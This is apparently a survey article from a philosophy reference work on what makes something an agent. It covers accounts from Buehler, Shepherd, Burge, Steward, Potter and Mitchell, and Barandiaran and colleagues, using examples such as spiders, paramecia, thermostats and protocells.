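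Buehler denies that the birder guides her attention whenever the endogenous system moves it, citing cases in which something draws a person's attention without capturing it. Suppose someone is looking for a green diamond in a display of green circles with one red diamond. The red diamond stands out, and the path of her eyes often bends towards it before some other process suppresses its influence. She is still guiding her search, although both systems have shaped the path. The endogenous system can also interfere. After people have searched repeatedly for green diamonds, green diamonds still attract their attention when the task changes to finding a red circle. That attraction comes from their own memories and works against what they are trying to do.

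Something narrower must therefore guide the search, and Buehler identifies it as four functions of the executive system. Switching sets up the task by activating the birder's image of a robin and the abilities she needs for the search. Maintenance keeps the image in working memory, the small store of information held ready for use. Resource allocation strengthens processes that help, for example by increasing the image's effect on the priority map. Inhibition weakens processes that interfere. If the birder also has a yellow warbler in mind, inhibition may reduce the pull of a yellow flower and suppress her urge to walk off for a drink.

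These functions might merely accompany guidance, so Buehler applies a test that philosophers of science use to identify the parts of a mechanism. If something is part of a capacity, exercising the capacity should change what the part does, and interfering with the part should change how well the capacity works. Searching for a green diamond produces the brain activity characteristic of storing an item in working memory. When experimenters fill people's working memory with other material, the search slows and distractors attract more attention. Buehler also cites experiments by Lavie and colleagues, in which people who had to do calculations or generate random numbers during a search shifted their attention to distractors more often.

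Damage to the visual cortex would also disrupt the search, yet nobody thinks the visual cortex guides it. *Agential capacities* answers that such damage would also disrupt many passive shifts of attention, such as the response to the flash, whereas regulation by the executive system specifically accompanies guided shifts.

Buehler gives two reasons for counting the executive system's work as the birder's own guidance. The system responds to her beliefs, intentions and perceptions, and it coordinates processes across most of her mind and body for the sake of her goals. He says no other known psychological structure does both. This explains well why someone in the cold room guides her fetching of a jumper but not her shivering. When she fetches the jumper, she remembers where she left it, steers round the furniture and may put the errand off if the phone rings, whereas her shivering does not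 respond to such things.

The commentaries published with *Guidance of Visual Attention* raise two objections. One draws on the psychologist Alan Baddeley's description of the central executive as virtually a homunculus, a little man in the head who does whatever the rest of a theory cannot explain. If a person guides her attention only because a homunculus inside her does so, we have not learned what guidance is. Buehler (2018), in *The central executive system*, argues that more recent research has answered earlier criticisms of the notion. His best evidence is that the executive's functions have measurable limits. Working memory holds about four items, and inhibition takes half to three-quarters of a second to establish full control over a distractor. A theory that makes such specific predictions does more than posit a homunculus.

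The other objection is that nobody guides shifts of attention. Attention goes to whichever location has the highest value, and the searcher finds out only afterwards whether the target is there. A mountain guide who led her party up one likely peak after another, checking at each summit whether it was the right one, would be a bad guide. The objection describes a single shift fairly, but the birder does correct her search as a whole. She avoids places where she has already looked and gets better at ignoring distractions.

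Habits are harder for Buehler's account to explain. A man who ties his shoelaces while planning his day is doing something, but his executive system may be occupied with the planning and not the laces. Buehler believes his claim holds for all human action, though he argues for it only in the case of attention. He could say that the executive system is ready to take over if a lace snaps, just as Frankfurt's driver is ready to take over if the car swerves. But agency would then depend on readiness again, and the driving instructor example shows that readiness is not enough.

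Buehler's account clearly covers humans and other primates. He thinks that other mammals and possibly birds have executive functions, but that it is unclear whether sharks and spiders do. Jellyfish, worms and single-celled organisms may have no psychology at all. In *Explicating agency*, Buehler (2022) doesn't claim that an executive system is necessary for agency. If he did, his account would be too closely fitted to brains like ours, and Frankfurt's spider might not qualify as an agent. He is describing how actual people guide their attention, much as a physiologist might describe how the human heart pumps blood without saying what every heart must be like. He therefore doesn't tell us what makes something guidance in other creatures.

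Buehler conjectures that every agent has some central structure that coordinates its sub-systems. This structure need not be psychological, and he mentions that one might even count the membrane of a single cell. The spider could then count as an agent again, but the conjecture drops most of the detail that made the account convincing for humans. A phone's operating system also switches between tasks, allots memory and suspends processes that get in the way, and few people would conclude that the phone guides what it does. Buehler could reply that the coordination must serve the individual's own goals, but we would then need to know which things have goals of their own.

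### Control as success that can be repeated

Joshua Shepherd argues in *The Shape of Agency* (2021) that a description of mechanisms cannot by itself explain control. He makes the point against Wayne Wu's proposal that intentions guide action by directing attention. Wu requires the intention to direct attention appropriately, but attention can go wrong just as movement can, so "appropriately" needs explaining as much as "in the right way" did. Appealing to the executive system raises the same problem, since an intention might disturb that system by accident and happen to produce the intended result.

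Shepherd begins with an example of a lucky success. Frankie, a batter who has never hit a home run, intends to hit one, shuts his eyes, swings hard and succeeds. His intention helped to cause the home run, and the result matched what he intended. But if the ball had come in an inch higher or slightly faster, he would probably have missed. Shepherd concludes that Frankie had little control, because an agent with control can repeat a success when conditions vary.

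His definition uses the notion of a plan-state. This is a mental state, such as an intention, that represents something as to be done, helps to move the agent towards it and belongs to the agent and not merely to one of her sub-systems. To measure control, fix a plan-state, a standard for how closely behaviour must match the plan, and a well-chosen set of *N* circumstances. The plan-state must play a causal role in the agent's behaviour in all of them. If the behaviour meets the standard in *n* of the circumstances, then

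control = *n* / *N*.

For example, darts player Bill aims at the bullseye in 100 circumstances and hits it 11 times, so his control by that standard is 0.11. He lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so by those looser standards his control is 0.46 and 0.82.

The score depends on which circumstances we choose. Shepherd requires a set large enough that adding more cases would make no real difference to the result, and he requires us to state clearly what stays fixed and what varies. Someone might score 0.8 across one set and 0.26 across another in which she is tired or anxious. Shepherd sees no need to average these into a single true figure, because the average would hide the reasons for the difference.

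A digger wasp illustrates this. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the burrow, then comes out to pull it inside. In the traditional story, if someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, however often this happens. Shepherd notes that the facts may be more complicated. If the story is right and the wasp has a plan-state, she has a good deal of control when undisturbed and very little when someone keeps moving the cricket. Her success rate in either set of conditions does not depend on the observer, who only chooses which conditions to ask about.

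### The climber again

Shepherd uses this notion of control to say what it is for a plan to cause behaviour in the right way. The relevant set must start from the actual situation, including the agent's mood and energy, and cover the ways in which it might have varied. The causation is non-deviant if three conditions hold:

- The behaviour matches the plan to a degree that is normal for this agent across the set.
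- The causal route that produced the behaviour leads to such a match often enough across the set.
- The plan is among the causes of the behaviour.

In the climber's case, we hold fixed the intention and the horror it causes, and vary such things as the wind, the dampness of the rope and the strength of his fright. When people let go of ropes on purpose, the usual route from intention to muscles works nearly every time. A route through fright is presumably erratic, and might open his hands on one occasion but make him clutch the rope on another. If so, the second condition fails, and the climber did not exercise control when his hands opened. This explanation is not circular, because we can apply it without already knowing when an agent is in control.

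Shepherd's account has an advantage over the proposal that the climber's movement lacked sensitivity to the details of his intention. Erasmus Mayr describes a man who can wiggle his ears in only one way. Another man cannot wiggle his ears at all, but his intention to do so sets them wiggling by some freakish route. Neither man's ears would have moved without the intention, but neither man's movement depends on the details of what he intends. Shepherd can still tell the two men apart, because only the first can do it again. He can also explain the case of the neurologist who stimulates the climber's muscles to match the climber's intentions. If the arrangement is dependable, it causes the movements non-deviantly, just as an artificial nerve would.

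But a strange route can also be dependable. Di Nucci points out that it is no coincidence when a horrified climber loses his grip, since fright often has that effect. Suppose that this climber's hands would open every time. Shepherd considers a similar case, in which an angel balancing on the head of a pin intends to fall. The angel's intentions produce only random movements, but any movement will make it fall. Shepherd accepts that the angel's falls are non-deviant, and says that success is sometimes easy.

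That may be right for the angel, but suppose a man intends to blush so that he will seem modest, and the intention embarrasses him, which makes him blush. Even if this happens every time, so that he reliably gets the result he planned, the blush seems to be something that happens to him. Shepherd could point out that a more detailed plan would usually reveal a lack of control, since fright is unlikely to open a climber's fingers one at a time, even if the climber planned it that way. But the man who blushes has no more detailed plan. A lack of dependability explains why Frankie's home run was a fluke, but dependability does not seem to be enough to make a movement an action.

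Shepherd's definition is less tied to brains like ours than Buehler's account, because it mentions no particular psychological system or part of the brain. It covers any agent with plan-states, which Shepherd says can be simpler than human intentions. A rat that represents food at the end of the left-hand path could qualify, as could a spider that represents where it is going, but not a bacterium that represents nothing. Shepherd still thinks that simpler systems can have some of the ingredients of agency if their behaviour coherently and reliably meets standards that come from their own needs, and he declines to say exactly where agency begins.

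The thermostat copes with open windows and hard frosts, so it would have a high degree of control under Shepherd's definition if its setting counted as a plan-state. Shepherd agrees that a device or a sub-system can have control in the engineer's sense without being an agent. His definition excludes the thermostat because it requires the plan-state to be a mental state of an agent, and he relies on an intuitive understanding of which states those are. We can therefore use his definition to judge how much control an agent has only once we have some other way of knowing that it is an agent.

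## Agency as a power of the whole organism

Some philosophers think the agent is the organism as a whole. On their view, fetching a jumper is an action because the person herself does it, whereas shivering is only something that happens in her. We can draw the same distinction for spiders without first deciding whether they have intentions or executive systems. But an organism does everything by means of its parts, so the view's defenders have to explain what it is for the whole to act.

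### How a paramecium eats

In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) held that an organism can act without perceiving or representing anything. He described primitive action as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that comes from its central behavioural capacities and not just from its subsystems. He gave much the same account, often word for word, in a 2010 book, which Pollon (2019) discusses in detail in *Agency in the Natural World*.

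Burge did not mean this as a definition. He started from examples that strike us as active, such as swimming, eating, mating, navigating and parenting. Fish and people swim, and so does a paramecium, a single-celled organism. When a paramecium eats, it turns the side with its gullet toward the food. Burge attributes the eating and the turning to the whole organism, but the widening of the gullet only to a part of it. The movement of proteins through the paramecium's membrane doesn't involve unified behaviour by the whole organism.

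Burge thought that this kind of agency evolved before perception, and that philosophers who require beliefs and intentions for action "hyper-intellectualize" it. But he didn't count everything an organism does as action. Some processes, such as a neuron's firing or the small jumps our eyes make, belong to parts of an animal and are not its behaviour. Shivering, coughing, sneezing and a deer's freezing in the headlights are behaviour of the whole animal, and usually useful to it, but Burge calls them passive because they don't come from its central capacities.

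This account therefore depends almost entirely on what "central" means. Burge says that in larger animals, central processes are roughly those that the central nervous system controls. He thinks we can begin to draw a similar distinction between central and other processes in creatures that have no central nervous system.

### The search for a centre

Pollon looks for a centre in single cells that could play this role. The nucleus, the obvious candidate, is unsuitable because it regulates nearly everything a cell does, including digestion. If we count only what it controls directly, we leave out swimming. When light makes a swimming alga turn, sensors in its outer membrane let charged particles into the cell, and these change the beat of the hair-like structures that propel it. The membrane can't be the centre either, because it also controls which substances enter and leave the cell.

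The same problem arises in animals with brains. The hypothalamus starts and stops shivering, and the brain stem controls coughing. If control by the central nervous system were enough for action, shivering and coughing would both be actions. We could limit the centre to the cerebral hemispheres, but they work largely by representing things. The account would then exclude the paramecium and become the kind of theory Burge rejected.

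Pollon concludes that no biological finding could refute Burge's account, and that it is therefore trivial. Whatever biologists discover, a defender can keep the examples and adjust what counts as central. This is a little harsh, since Burge never said that one organ must be in charge, and control might be spread across many parts. But digestion is also coordinated, and so is a sleeper's breathing, which involves the diaphragm, ribs and airway and serves the whole body. The phrase "central behavioural capacities" doesn't help us decide whether the sleeper's breathing is an action, so we have to consult our intuitions about the case. Burge's account may well be true, but it adds little to what we already thought about disputed cases.

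Pollon's alternative is easier to test. He identifies basic agency with what he calls utopic behaviour, in which an organism moves towards the best overall place for it, given needs that often compete. His examples include the water flea *Daphnia*, which moves up and down in the water each day and uses several senses to balance its needs. If simple organisms were found to make one fixed movement in response to one signal, that would count against Pollon's account. Its weakness is that it ties agency to changing place, and so leaves out actions such as scratching one's head while sitting in an armchair.

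### Settling what was open

Helen Steward also treats agency as a power that many animals share, but she thinks its existence rules out determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argued that there could be no agents in a deterministic world, a view she calls Agency Incompatibilism.

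Steward (2014), in *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom*, starts from a contrast between animals and inanimate things. A brick can break a window, but only because somebody threw it. We ordinarily think that earlier events influence an animal's action without determining it, and that the animal itself turns that influence into movement. Steward argues that if something else wholly caused the animal to do this, that other thing would be the ultimate source of the movement.

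Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, sets out her main argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Whenever an agent acts, some matters are up to it at that time.
2. A matter is up to an agent when it acts only if the agent settles it then.
3. Nobody can settle a matter that is already settled.
4. If determinism is true, every matter was settled long before any agent existed.
5. So if determinism is true, nothing ever acts.

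The argument depends on a strict sense of "settle". In Clarke's reconstruction, an action settles whether something is the case if the action guarantees the answer, given the laws of nature, and nothing earlier did. The woman at the bus stop settles at 8:14 whether her arm rises then. She could not do so if the state of the world at any earlier time had already guaranteed that her arm would rise.

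Steward requires less openness than many opponents of determinism, who often say that a free person must have been able to choose differently with exactly the same reasons and desires. She accepts that someone's character may make a different choice inconceivable, and requires only that the particular action might not have occurred. For example, it may be inevitable that a hungry cow will graze this morning, as long as it isn't inevitable that she will take this particular mouthful.

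She also rejects the suggestion that an action has its source in the agent when it comes from a decision or intention. Like Kent Bach, she points out that we do many things without thinking. She adds that we have to regard something as an agent before we can ask whether it decides anything.

### Cows, spiders and perhaps earthworms

In *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee* (2014), Steward lists four features that she thinks belong to our ordinary concept of an agent. An agent can move all or part of its body. It has some form of subjectivity, or point of view. It has at least rudimentary states such as trying, wanting or perceiving. And it settles some matters about how its body moves.

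Clarke reports that Steward counts cows and spiders as agents, and perhaps earthworms, so her standard for agency is probably stricter than Burge's. A paramecium moves itself, but it is doubtful that it has a point of view or wants anything. Steward's conditions are less demanding than Davidson's, since wanting and perceiving in her sense don't require language.

The first three features mostly determine where this line falls. Steward allows that an unstable atom can settle a matter by emitting a particle at a time that nothing earlier determined, yet atoms are not agents. We also could not find out whether an earthworm is an agent by checking whether its next turn is really open, because no observation of the worm would show this. In practice we would have to ask whether it perceives and wants things, as we would on several other accounts.

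### Two senses of "settle"

Compatibilists about agency think there could be agents in a deterministic world. Clarke replies on their behalf that "settle" has more than one sense. Suppose he reads about the Kennedy assassination and makes up his mind about whether Oswald acted alone. He settles what he believes at that moment, because until then his mind was not made up. Even if the state of the world long ago guaranteed his conclusion, and so settled it in one sense, he still settles it in another sense when he makes up his mind. The third step of Steward's argument is true only if "settle" has the same sense throughout, and the first two steps may be true only in the weaker sense.

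Steward concedes that talking about settling a matter "at a time" doesn't rule out the weaker sense. She answers that the structure of our concept of agency is an empirical question, and that both common intuitions and evidence from developmental psychology suggest we mean the stronger sense. She doesn't claim that this evidence is conclusive.

Even if she is right about how people think, they might give up the stronger sense if they had to. If physicists established tomorrow that determinism is true, we would still need to distinguish Frankfurt's walking spider from the one moved by strings, and it would be natural to keep saying that only the first walks. This is some reason to think openness is not essential to the distinction.

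Steward would object to the way this case is set up. Beebee (2014) explains in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation* that Steward thinks a deterministic world would contain no creatures organised as we and goats are, so it couldn't look just like ours but contain no actions. Steward follows the philosopher Nancy Cartwright in holding that physical laws apply strictly only in limited conditions, and she sees no good reason to believe that they cover what happens when a goat blunders into an experiment. If that is correct, accepting her view requires us to give up very little. But her claim is about the laws of nature, and we can't establish it from the concept of agency. Steward now says that she finds indeterminism plausible on independent grounds.

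*Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism* (2013) agrees with her in rejecting the standard theory and the idea that all causation runs from the parts to the whole, but finds that agency is compatible with determinism. Christian List goes further and argues, according to *No Easy Compatibilism*, that an agent's options can be open even if physics is deterministic.

If the spider's action is open, nothing that happens beforehand, including its hunger and what it has seen, guarantees that it will step forward, so it may seem a matter of luck when it does. Stockdale (2024), in *Agency incompatibilism, luck, and intelligibility*, describes luck as one of the most formidable obstacles for libertarians, who believe that we have free will and that it requires determinism to be false. Steward's answer relies on agents having a two-way power, to act or to refrain. But the spider had both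 options whichever one it took, so having them doesn't explain why it stepped forward.

### Eight conditions

Steward admits that indeterminism would not be enough for agency, since an animal's parts might still determine everything it does even if its past did not. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, try to show how an organism can be a cause in its own right without having any powers outside the scope of science.

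They think three arguments make philosophers doubt this. According to the first, events in the environment determine what the organism does. According to the second, the real cause is some part or state of the organism, such as a particular circuit or desire. According to the third, the real causes are the smallest physical constituents of the whole organism, and descriptions at larger scales only summarise what these do. Potter and Mitchell propose eight conditions that together are meant to answer all three arguments:

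- **Thermodynamic autonomy.** A membrane or skin separates the organism from its surroundings and lets it maintain a different physical state inside. Receptors in the boundary can pass on a signal that a chemical is present without letting the chemical in.
- **Persistence.** The organism must last long enough to have effects. A rock lasts because it is hard, but an organism lasts by continually renewing a pattern of activity while its atoms come and go.
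- **Endogenous activity.** The organism is active without being prodded, so outside events adjust what it is doing but do not simply set it going. In brain scans, a specific task typically changes activity in the relevant areas by only 1–2% of the background level.
- **Holistic integration.** The parts constantly affect one another, which makes it hard to single out one of them as the cause. For example, activity in the visual cortex changes when an animal runs. Even in a bacterium, the state of the whole cell affects how it moves towards food.
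- **Low-level indeterminacy.** Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for what a physical system will do next. Potter and Mitchell conclude that the smallest constituents do not fix the future, which leaves room for larger-scale causes.
- **Multiple realisability.** Many microscopic arrangements can make up the same larger pattern, and what happens next may depend only on the pattern.
- **Historicity.** Evolution and learning have shaped the organism to respond to some patterns and ignore others. This history explains why a signal means food to the organism, and why it reacts as it does.
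- **Agent-level normativity.** Things are good or bad for the whole organism, because it is the whole that survives and reproduces or fails to. A neuron does not feel rewards or punishments.

Potter and Mitchell think each of these comes in degrees, so organisms can differ in how much of each they have. They think free will also requires the ability to reason about one's own reasons, so they do not claim that every agent in their sense has it. All their examples are alive, but they do not limit agency to living things.

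The fourth condition, integration, is less decisive than its proponents suggest. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, but the striking still causes the flame. Similarly, a brain circuit can cause a movement even though its effect depends on what the rest of the brain is doing. An explanation that mentions only the circuit is therefore incomplete, but the circuit may still be a cause.

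### Do the parts do all the work?

The hardest objection for Potter and Mitchell comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Whenever a whole organism seems to cause something, its parts are in a particular arrangement. If that arrangement is enough to produce the effect, Kim asks, what does the whole organism contribute?

Potter and Mitchell answer by asking what the effect depends on. Suppose a neuron fires if at least ten signals reach it within a short time, and twelve arrive. It would also have fired if a different twelve had arrived, or fifteen, but not if only seven had. The firing depends on whether at least ten signals arrive, not on which ones. Potter and Mitchell conclude that the cause is the larger pattern.

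Kim could reply that these twelve signals were still enough to make the neuron fire, and that the "pattern" is just a less detailed description of them. But it doesn't follow that the pattern is not a cause, and Beebee describes two ways to resist that inference. James Woodward holds that a higher-level state, such as a desire, can be a cause even when the physical details are a sufficient cause. List and Peter Menzies argue that in some cases only the higher-level state is the cause, because the effect depends on it and not on the details.

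Neither reply needs a gap in the physical laws, and neither does the neuron example. The neuron would still depend on the number of signals in the same way even if every signal were predetermined. Potter and Mitchell count low-level indeterminacy as necessary for agency, but they don't need it to answer Kim. This strengthens their answer, because some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic.

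This answer to Kim applies to far too many things. A thermostat switches on the heating because the room is cold, and it would do the same if the air molecules were arranged differently at the same temperature. Steward makes a similar point about a stone that breaks a window. The stone's mass matters to whether the window breaks, but that doesn't make the stone an agent. She wants to show that the animal itself has a special kind of influence over its parts.

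Steward's best argument for this influence is about coincidence. When an animal dances, neurons in many regions of its brain have to fire at the right moments. Earlier events in the brain may account for each firing, but Steward thinks they don't explain why all the firings fit together so well. We can explain this by saying that the animal was trying to dance. She thinks that coordinating the neurons is part of what it is for an animal to try, and that the trying is not an earlier event that sets them off.

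We understand the firings better when we know what the animal was trying to do. But Beebee sees nothing in the argument that requires indeterminism. The coordination also has another explanation, since evolution and practice, which Potter and Mitchell emphasise, have shaped the animal's brain so that its parts work together in this way. A critic of Steward could say that this history explains why the coordination is no coincidence, without giving the whole animal any extra power now.

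Potter and Mitchell also use their last condition to argue against the standard theory, which they too say leaves out the agent. They argue that only an agent can have beliefs and desires, and that when all of these work together, with the meaning that history has given them, that is causation by the agent. But a defender of the standard theory can agree, since Davidson already regarded a person's reasons as states of that person. If agent causation is no more than this, it is hard to see what the two sides still disagree about.

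So Kim's objection does not show that organisms cause nothing. We can say literally that a spider crossed the floor while accepting that its parts were enough to produce every movement. But this modest kind of causation by the whole doesn't separate actions from other things an organism's body does. A woman meets all eight conditions while sneezing. The sneeze benefits her as a whole by clearing her airway, and evolution presumably shaped the response for that reason. So we can use the conditions at most to identify which things are agents, not which of their movements are actions.

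Potter doesn't think organisms control everything that serves their purposes. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025), he argues that the evidence does not support the literal claim that growing organisms purposively control their own development. Yet an embryo is also integrated, active from within and shaped by evolution for the good of the whole. So something else must distinguish what an organism controls from what merely happens for its benefit. Burge names this difference with the phrase "central behavioural capacities" but doesn't explain it.

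## Agency as self-maintenance

Some philosophers and biologists think a system has goals of its own only if its continued existence depends on what it does. A bacterium that keeps failing to find food eventually dies, whereas a thermostat's existence doesn't depend on keeping the room warm. On this view, the system must also have a self-maintaining organisation, a set of processes that produce and repair one another and so keep the whole in existence. They call such systems "autonomous", in a sense unrelated to rational self-government.

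The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant. A knife gets its purpose from its maker or user, but Kant thought that each part of an organism is both a means and an end for the others (Nahas 2025, *Organisms as Agents*). Modern versions try to turn this into a test for agency that, unlike Burge's talk of "central" capacities, doesn't rely on our intuitions about cases.

### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start by describing an agent, they hope uncontroversially, as a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. A norm here is a standard by which the system can succeed or fail. They draw three conditions for agency from this description, and hold that each is necessary and that together they are sufficient.

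The condition of individuality requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because people find it useful to group them. The parts of a clock are at least joined together, but someone still has to decide what counts as part of the clock. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that an artefact's identity depends on the people who recognise it, whereas an organism's identity is its own. Barandiaran and colleagues add that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, who is also an agent, would need a second observer, and so on.

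Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of its interactions with the environment. This is hard to define. An agent doesn't always supply most of the energy for what it does, since a gliding bird lets the wind supply most of it. Statistical evidence that changes in the system come before changes around it would hardly distinguish a woman who dives off a cliff from one who falls off, because gravity and air resistance dominate both descents.

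Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. They express this in three equations:

1. dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
2. dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
3. Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of the environment. *Q* is all the conditions that govern how the two interact, and *p* is the conditions that the agent can alter. In Equations 1 and 2, the change in each state depends on both states and on *Q*. These equations are symmetrical, so we can't tell from them which state is the agent's. Equation 3 breaks the symmetry, because the change in *p* depends on *S* alone. Equation 3 holds only for a limited time, *T*.

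While the diver stands on the ledge, *S* includes her posture and muscle tension, *E* includes the rock and the air, and *p* includes her contact with the rock. During *T*, her muscles contract in a certain order and the contact ends. From then on, she and her surroundings interact under the conditions of free fall. A woman who falls because the ledge crumbles ends up under the same conditions, but her own state did not bring them about. The cliff edge, without which the same leap would only be a hop, belongs to *Q* but not to *p*, since the diver can't alter it.

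Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as part of a system's state. If we count contact with the rock as part of *S* and *E*, the equations no longer show an asymmetry. The asymmetry requirement is also easy to meet. A thermostat meets it because its state changes whether the heating is on, and so changes how the house and the weather affect each other.

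The remaining condition, normativity, rules out cases like the tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease, which comes from her own body but isn't something she does. An agent's changes to the interaction must be subject to a norm, so that they can go wrong, as a bacterium's do when it fails to reach food. Planets don't meet this condition because they can't fail to follow the laws of nature. The norm must also come from the system itself, so a robot doesn't acquire one just because an observer judges that it has performed well.

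Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction answer to its own norm? | Is it an agent here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes, it makes and renews its own membrane | No, the flow across the membrane is not its doing | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
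| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes, her body maintains itself | Yes, her body produces the movement | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes, its body maintains itself | No, the mother does the warming | Yes, its body has to stay warm enough to live | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes, it maintains itself, including its membrane | Yes, its metabolism drives the movement | Yes, the movement helps it to keep itself going | Yes |

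The verdicts apply to particular interactions. The woman with the tremor is still an agent when she makes tea, and the kitten is one when it pounces. This is an advantage over Potter and Mitchell's eight conditions, which we could use at most to determine which things are agents.

But shivering seems to meet all three conditions. The shivering person is an individual, her muscles produce the movement, and it keeps her temperature within the range she needs to live. Barandiaran and colleagues try to exclude such cases by requiring the whole system to be involved, not just a sub-system that follows a fixed rule regardless of the rest, but they concede that the status of reflexes is unclear. So the three conditions don't solve Burge's problem of telling an organism's actions from the other useful things its body does.

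### Where the norms come from

Barandiaran and colleagues trace all three conditions to one kind of organisation. In a self-maintaining network, every process depends on at least one other process in the network and makes at least one other possible. Any of them would run down in isolation. We can use this mutual dependence to draw the system's boundary. A plant depends on sunlight but does nothing to keep the sun shining, so the sun belongs to its environment. The network also determines what counts as going wrong for the plant, since some changes would make the network fall apart.

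Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio have worked this out in more detail. Their theory distinguishes processes from constraints, as Corti (2023) explains in *Organizational normativity and teleology*. Processes transform matter and energy. A constraint influences a process but stays unchanged, at least while the process lasts. For example, an enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction without being consumed. Enzymes eventually break down, however, and the cell must make new ones. The ribosomes and messenger RNA it uses to make them also act as constraints, and the cell has to produce those too. Moreno and Mossio use the term "closure" for this kind of mutual dependence, in which the constraints together maintain the whole set.

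Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that closure gives organisms purposes of their own. An organism exists partly because of what it does, so we can explain its activity by what the activity achieves. Similarly, a heart should pump blood because otherwise the body would break down, and the heart with it.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, gives a very simple example. A protocell is a possible forerunner of the living cell, and the chemistry of an idealised one might be:

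- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

A turns into B and gives off waste (W). B turns into C and releases a molecule of membrane material (M). C then combines with food from outside (F) to make two molecules of A, so each turn of the cycle replaces the A it started with and adds another. The membrane holds all these chemicals together.

B has to yield M fast enough to replace the membrane as it decays. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough to keep the protocell from bursting, but fast enough to keep the cycle running. Nobody outside the protocell has chosen these rates. Barandiaran suggests that a protocell that regulates what crosses its membrane may already be acting, though we recognise agency more easily when a cell propels itself towards food.

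A tornado also sustains itself for a while, because its overall pattern helps keep the air moving in that pattern. But when the weather changes, the tornado disappears and can do nothing to prevent it, so Barandiaran doesn't count it as a full agent. Mossio and Bich say it is controversial whether such physical systems determine themselves even in some simpler sense.

### Habits that sustain themselves

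It would be hard to explain why anyone plays chess if metabolism were the only source of norms. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), Barandiaran and Rama look for a further source in habits. They compare a habit to a riverbed. The water carves the bed, and the deeper bed channels the water. Similarly, each time a person performs a habit, she strengthens the brain connections that make her likely to perform it again.

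A single habit of this kind is more like a parasite than a subject. But in an animal with a nervous system, habits support and modify one another, forming a network that can thrive or break down. A person's actions can therefore be good or bad for the network of habits that makes up her identity, as well as for her body.

Barandiaran and Rama also have to explain particular goals, such as getting a drink. Scientists often describe a goal as an attractor, a state towards which a system tends to move from many starting points. This description is incomplete, because it would count wherever a system ended up as its goal. The system could then never fail, and since every living thing eventually dies, death would be its main goal. Barandiaran and Rama propose that a goal temporarily shapes what an agent tends to do, gives way to other goals once achieved, and has a place in a larger structure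 of goals.

In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in her favourite glass. There is none in the refrigerator or the pantry, so she tries a shop and then a café, which has some. If the café had run out too, she would have needed another way to achieve the drink's purpose, such as feeling at ease with the other guests. The highest goal in the structure is to maintain the whole web of habits.

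On this proposal, behaviour has a goal only if the agent starts it in relation to the goal and can adjust it, or switch to other means, when something gets in the way. How the agent stops must also depend on whether it has succeeded. If it hasn't, it may try again or give up and turn to something else. A clockwork toy that walks into a wall and keeps moving its legs until the spring runs down meets none of these requirements.

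Nahas criticises an earlier version of the habit view, which Barandiaran developed with Ezequiel Di Paolo and Thomas Buhrmann. If a habit's purpose is to sustain itself, then the goal of waving to a waiter is to be able to wave again, but the goal is plainly to get his attention. Many actions also aren't habits. And if it is the habit that sustains itself, the goal seems to belong to the habit and not to the person. The clearest example of such a self-sustaining loop would then be alien hand syndrome, in which a person's hand acts against her will.

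Defenders can answer part of this objection by pointing to the larger structure of goals. The immediate goal of waving is to get the waiter's attention, and waving serves the web of habits only through other goals, such as having dinner. The web is also a more plausible owner of goals than any one habit. But people sometimes try to take apart their existing web. A drinker who moves to another city to get away from her friends, her routines and her idea of herself is pursuing a goal, and she is trying not to maintain her existing web of habits. Defenders could say that she is protecting some deeper part of the web, but they would need a way to identify that part without first asking what she is trying to do.

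### A need or a goal?

Defenders of the self-maintenance view usually argue that an organism ought to do certain things because "otherwise the system would cease to exist". Corti objects that this is only a fact about what the organism's existence depends on. No "ought" follows unless we add that the organism ought to exist.

Nahas mentions a standard counterexample to a related theory of functions that shows why the objection has force. A gas hose goes on leaking because the gas knocks out anyone who tries to mend it. The leak would end if the gas didn't have this effect, but knocking people out isn't what the gas ought to do. Defenders can reply that a leaking hose lacks closure, because its parts don't produce one another. But closure only adds more dependences of the same kind, and it is unclear how a large number of them could create a norm if one can't. Corti suggests that defenders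 might do better to stipulate the link between organisation and norms. If they did, they could no longer claim to have found the norms in nature.

A theory of agency needs only a standard by which behaviour can fail. It doesn't have to be a standard that the organism ought to meet, since a burglar's goal is still a goal even if he ought not to achieve it. The organism's survival is a less arbitrary standard than any that an observer might pick.

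A more serious problem is that needs are not the same as goals. Eighteenth-century sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C to stay alive, but most did not know what their diet lacked and did nothing to get it. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that an agent must also regulate its behaviour in ways that help meet its needs. That requirement is sensible, but the behaviour may be directed at something other than survival. A rat will work for water sweetened with saccharin, although saccharin gives it no energy. The rat is seeking the sweet taste, which is connected with survival only because sweet things usually contain sugar.

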